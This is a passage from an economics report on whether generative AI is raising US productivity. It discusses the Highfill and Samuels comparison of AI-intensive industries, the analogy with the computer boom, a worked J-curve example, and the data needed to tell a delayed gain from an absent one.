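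That reading depends on workers turning the time they save into output. It also cannot explain why growth was already strong in 2023, when few people used AI at work.

The information sector, which includes software publishers and data processing firms, offers more direct evidence. Its productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the economy's, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, so an effect should appear there early. But the sector also sells AI, and rising sales can raise its output per hour even if its own staff gain nothing from using AI. The sector is also a small part of the economy. If a sector produces 6% of output and its productivity grows five points faster than before, it adds only 0.3 points to national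 growth.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a small set of industries. Economists at Goldman Sachs reported in March 2026 that they had found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity for the economy as a whole, but had found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*).

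Erik Brynjolfsson, who ran the customer-service experiment, has long expected AI to raise national productivity. A few years ago he bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 on how fast productivity would grow this decade. Growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, which favors Brynjolfsson so far. But ChatGPT appeared nearly three years into that period, so he could win the bet even if he is wrong about AI's effect on productivity.

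### Industries that use more AI

Highfill and Samuels, the BEA economists, tried to get around the lack of an AI line in the accounts by comparing industries. They ranked 19 sectors by the share of companies that reported any use of AI, including tests, and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. In 2022 these were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, company management, and education. They then compared productivity in 61 industries before and after 2021:

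effect = change in AI-intensive industries − change in other industries

The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affected all industries alike, such as a recession. Highfill and Samuels report these average annual growth rates:

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 |
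| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

Under this method, heavy AI use is therefore associated with 2.1 points of extra TFP growth a year and 1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth. The TFP result is statistically significant at the 1% level, but the labour productivity result is significant only at the 10% level.

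In the table, labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew about as fast after 2021 as before. Nearly all of the 1.3 points comes from a sharp slowdown in the other industries, whose firms hardly used AI. The comparison therefore measures AI's effect only if the AI-intensive industries would have slowed just as much without AI. That is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic and interest rates rose steeply.

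The TFP result is somewhat more convincing, because TFP accelerated in the AI-intensive industries. Output growth rose from 4.0% to 5.3% a year in these industries and from 1.0% to 3.0% in the others. The increase was therefore 0.7 points smaller in the AI-intensive industries, a difference that could be due to chance. Their TFP growth still rose relative to that of other industries because the contribution of their inputs fell by even more in relative terms: 1.6 points for goods and services bought from other firms, 0.8 for labour and 0.5 for capital.

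The result is also fragile. When Highfill and Samuels rank industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the effect on TFP falls from 2.1 points to 0.9 and the effect on labour productivity falls from 1.3 to about 0.6, and neither is statistically significant. The only change in the list of AI-intensive sectors is that finance replaces education, and a finding about AI in general should not depend so much on that one substitution.

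The "after" period also covers little of the generative AI era. Half of it is 2022, and ChatGPT existed for only one month of that year, so the 2022 data show almost nothing about generative AI. In that year, 5.2% of companies reported using AI and another 24.6% did not know whether they did. Highfill and Samuels also give all industries equal weight and do not separate firms that make AI from those that use it. They call their results preliminary, and the paper is more useful as a method to repeat with data from 2024 onwards than as a measurement of AI's effects.

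### The computer boom

Economists who expect a delayed gain usually cite computers. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, and other commentators now say the same about AI.

According to Highfill and Samuels, the puzzle was resolved about 13 years after Solow's remark, when economists agreed that producing and investing in information technology had supplied over a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. The agreement came partly because more years of data had become available and partly because the economy had changed, as progress in computer chips sped up in the 1990s and firms bought far more equipment.

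Better statistics also played a part. In 1996, BEA began using the chained quantity measures described earlier, which reflect buyers' shift towards products that become cheaper. In 1999, it began counting software as investment, which added companies' software spending to GDP. BLS extended its use of quality-adjusted prices, so a faster computer sold at last year's price counted as more output.

The computer boom is therefore a reason for patience, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. TFP growth in those years came mainly from producing information technology, and economists found only limited evidence that the technology made its users more productive beyond the direct return on their investment. American computer and chip makers improved their products rapidly, and the gain appeared in American output. If, as Furman assumes, about 90% of the computers for today's data centres come from abroad,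 much of the corresponding gain will appear in other countries' statistics.

AI models are the exception because American companies develop most of the leading ones. Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates suggest that measured productivity in the AI industry could rise enormously if statisticians adjusted AI services for quality, as they did with computers.

Economists may also infer too much from the single example of the computer, which they remember because it eventually raised productivity. A technology that never raised productivity much would have looked equally disappointing in its first few years.

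### How the J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain the delay by arguing that the J-curve seen in individual firms also applies to the whole economy, and that part of it is a measurement error. To use a new technology well, firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and try things that fail. This work creates a lasting asset, as building a factory does, but statisticians record the hours and not the asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build up these assets, and too high later, when the assets help produce goods that statisticians do count.

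Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year. For three years it diverts $20 worth of work a year into reorganising around AI, and each dollar invested yields 20 cents a year from the following year. Hours and ordinary capital don't change.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | Return on past investment | Measured output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | – |
| 1 | $20 | $0 | $980 | −2.0% |
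| 2 | $20 | $4 | $984 | 0.4% |
| 3 | $20 | $8 | $988 | 0.4% |
| 4 | $0 | $12 | $1,012 | 2.4% |

In year 1 productivity seems to fall by 2%, although people work as well as before. In year 4 it seems to jump by 2.4%, mostly because they go back to producing things that appear in GDP. The error in measured TFP growth in any year is

error ≈ (increase in returns − increase in unmeasured investment) ÷ output

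The hidden investment holds growth down only when it increases. In years 2 and 3 it continues at the same rate, and growth is already positive again.

There is good historical evidence that reorganisation is costly. A February 2026 speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) warns that firms will have to retrain workers, develop new practices and pay for experiments to get the full benefit of AI, and compares this with electrification. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* suggests that firms may be busy learning new tools instead of rethinking how they do business. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) predicts that AI will need time and complementary investment to reach its full potential.

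The J-curve fits recent American data less well than its supporters suggest. It implies that productivity growth will first weaken, but growth has been stronger since 2023 than in the decade before. Other causes may have masked the dip, or the hidden investment may have been too small to matter. The economy probably hasn't reached the rising part of the curve, because firms are still adopting AI and most use it lightly, so the investment should still be increasing. If the J-curve is at work now, it is lowering measured productivity growth, and the pickup needs another explanation.

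### Telling delay from absence

AI would have little visible effect on productivity at first whether its gains are delayed or absent. To tell which is the case, economists need data on the hidden investment. If firms are at the bottom of a J-curve, surveys should find them spending more and more hours on training and redesigning work. If firms have bought subscriptions and changed nothing else, no delayed gain is building up. The Danish finding that some chatbot users had taken on the work of fitting AI into their firms is some evidence of investment, but it doesn't show how many hours they spent on that work.

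Economists also need to follow the same firms for several years. If the gain is only delayed, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms that started later or only bought the tools. Testing this requires linking surveys of AI use to company accounts. Highfill and Samuels recommend that the Census Bureau ask the same questions every year, publish more detail by industry and reduce the number of "don't know" answers. They had to treat all use of AI alike, because only some of the surveys asked how much firms used it, and the answer options kept changing.

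Measuring productivity also requires accurate records of hours. Fortune describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who saved time with AI but filled it with other tasks, took fewer breaks and mostly ended up working longer. If official statistics miss such extra hours, the output from them will appear as higher productivity.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity in the United States by 2.3% over three years, a forecast economists can check around the start of 2029. If firms that have used AI intensively throughout still report gains of a few tenths of a percent, delay will be a much weaker explanation for the small effect. Checking the forecast against national productivity data will take longer. A gain of about 0.75 percentage points a year would, by the earlier rough calculation, take 44 quarters, or 11 years, to distinguish from noise.
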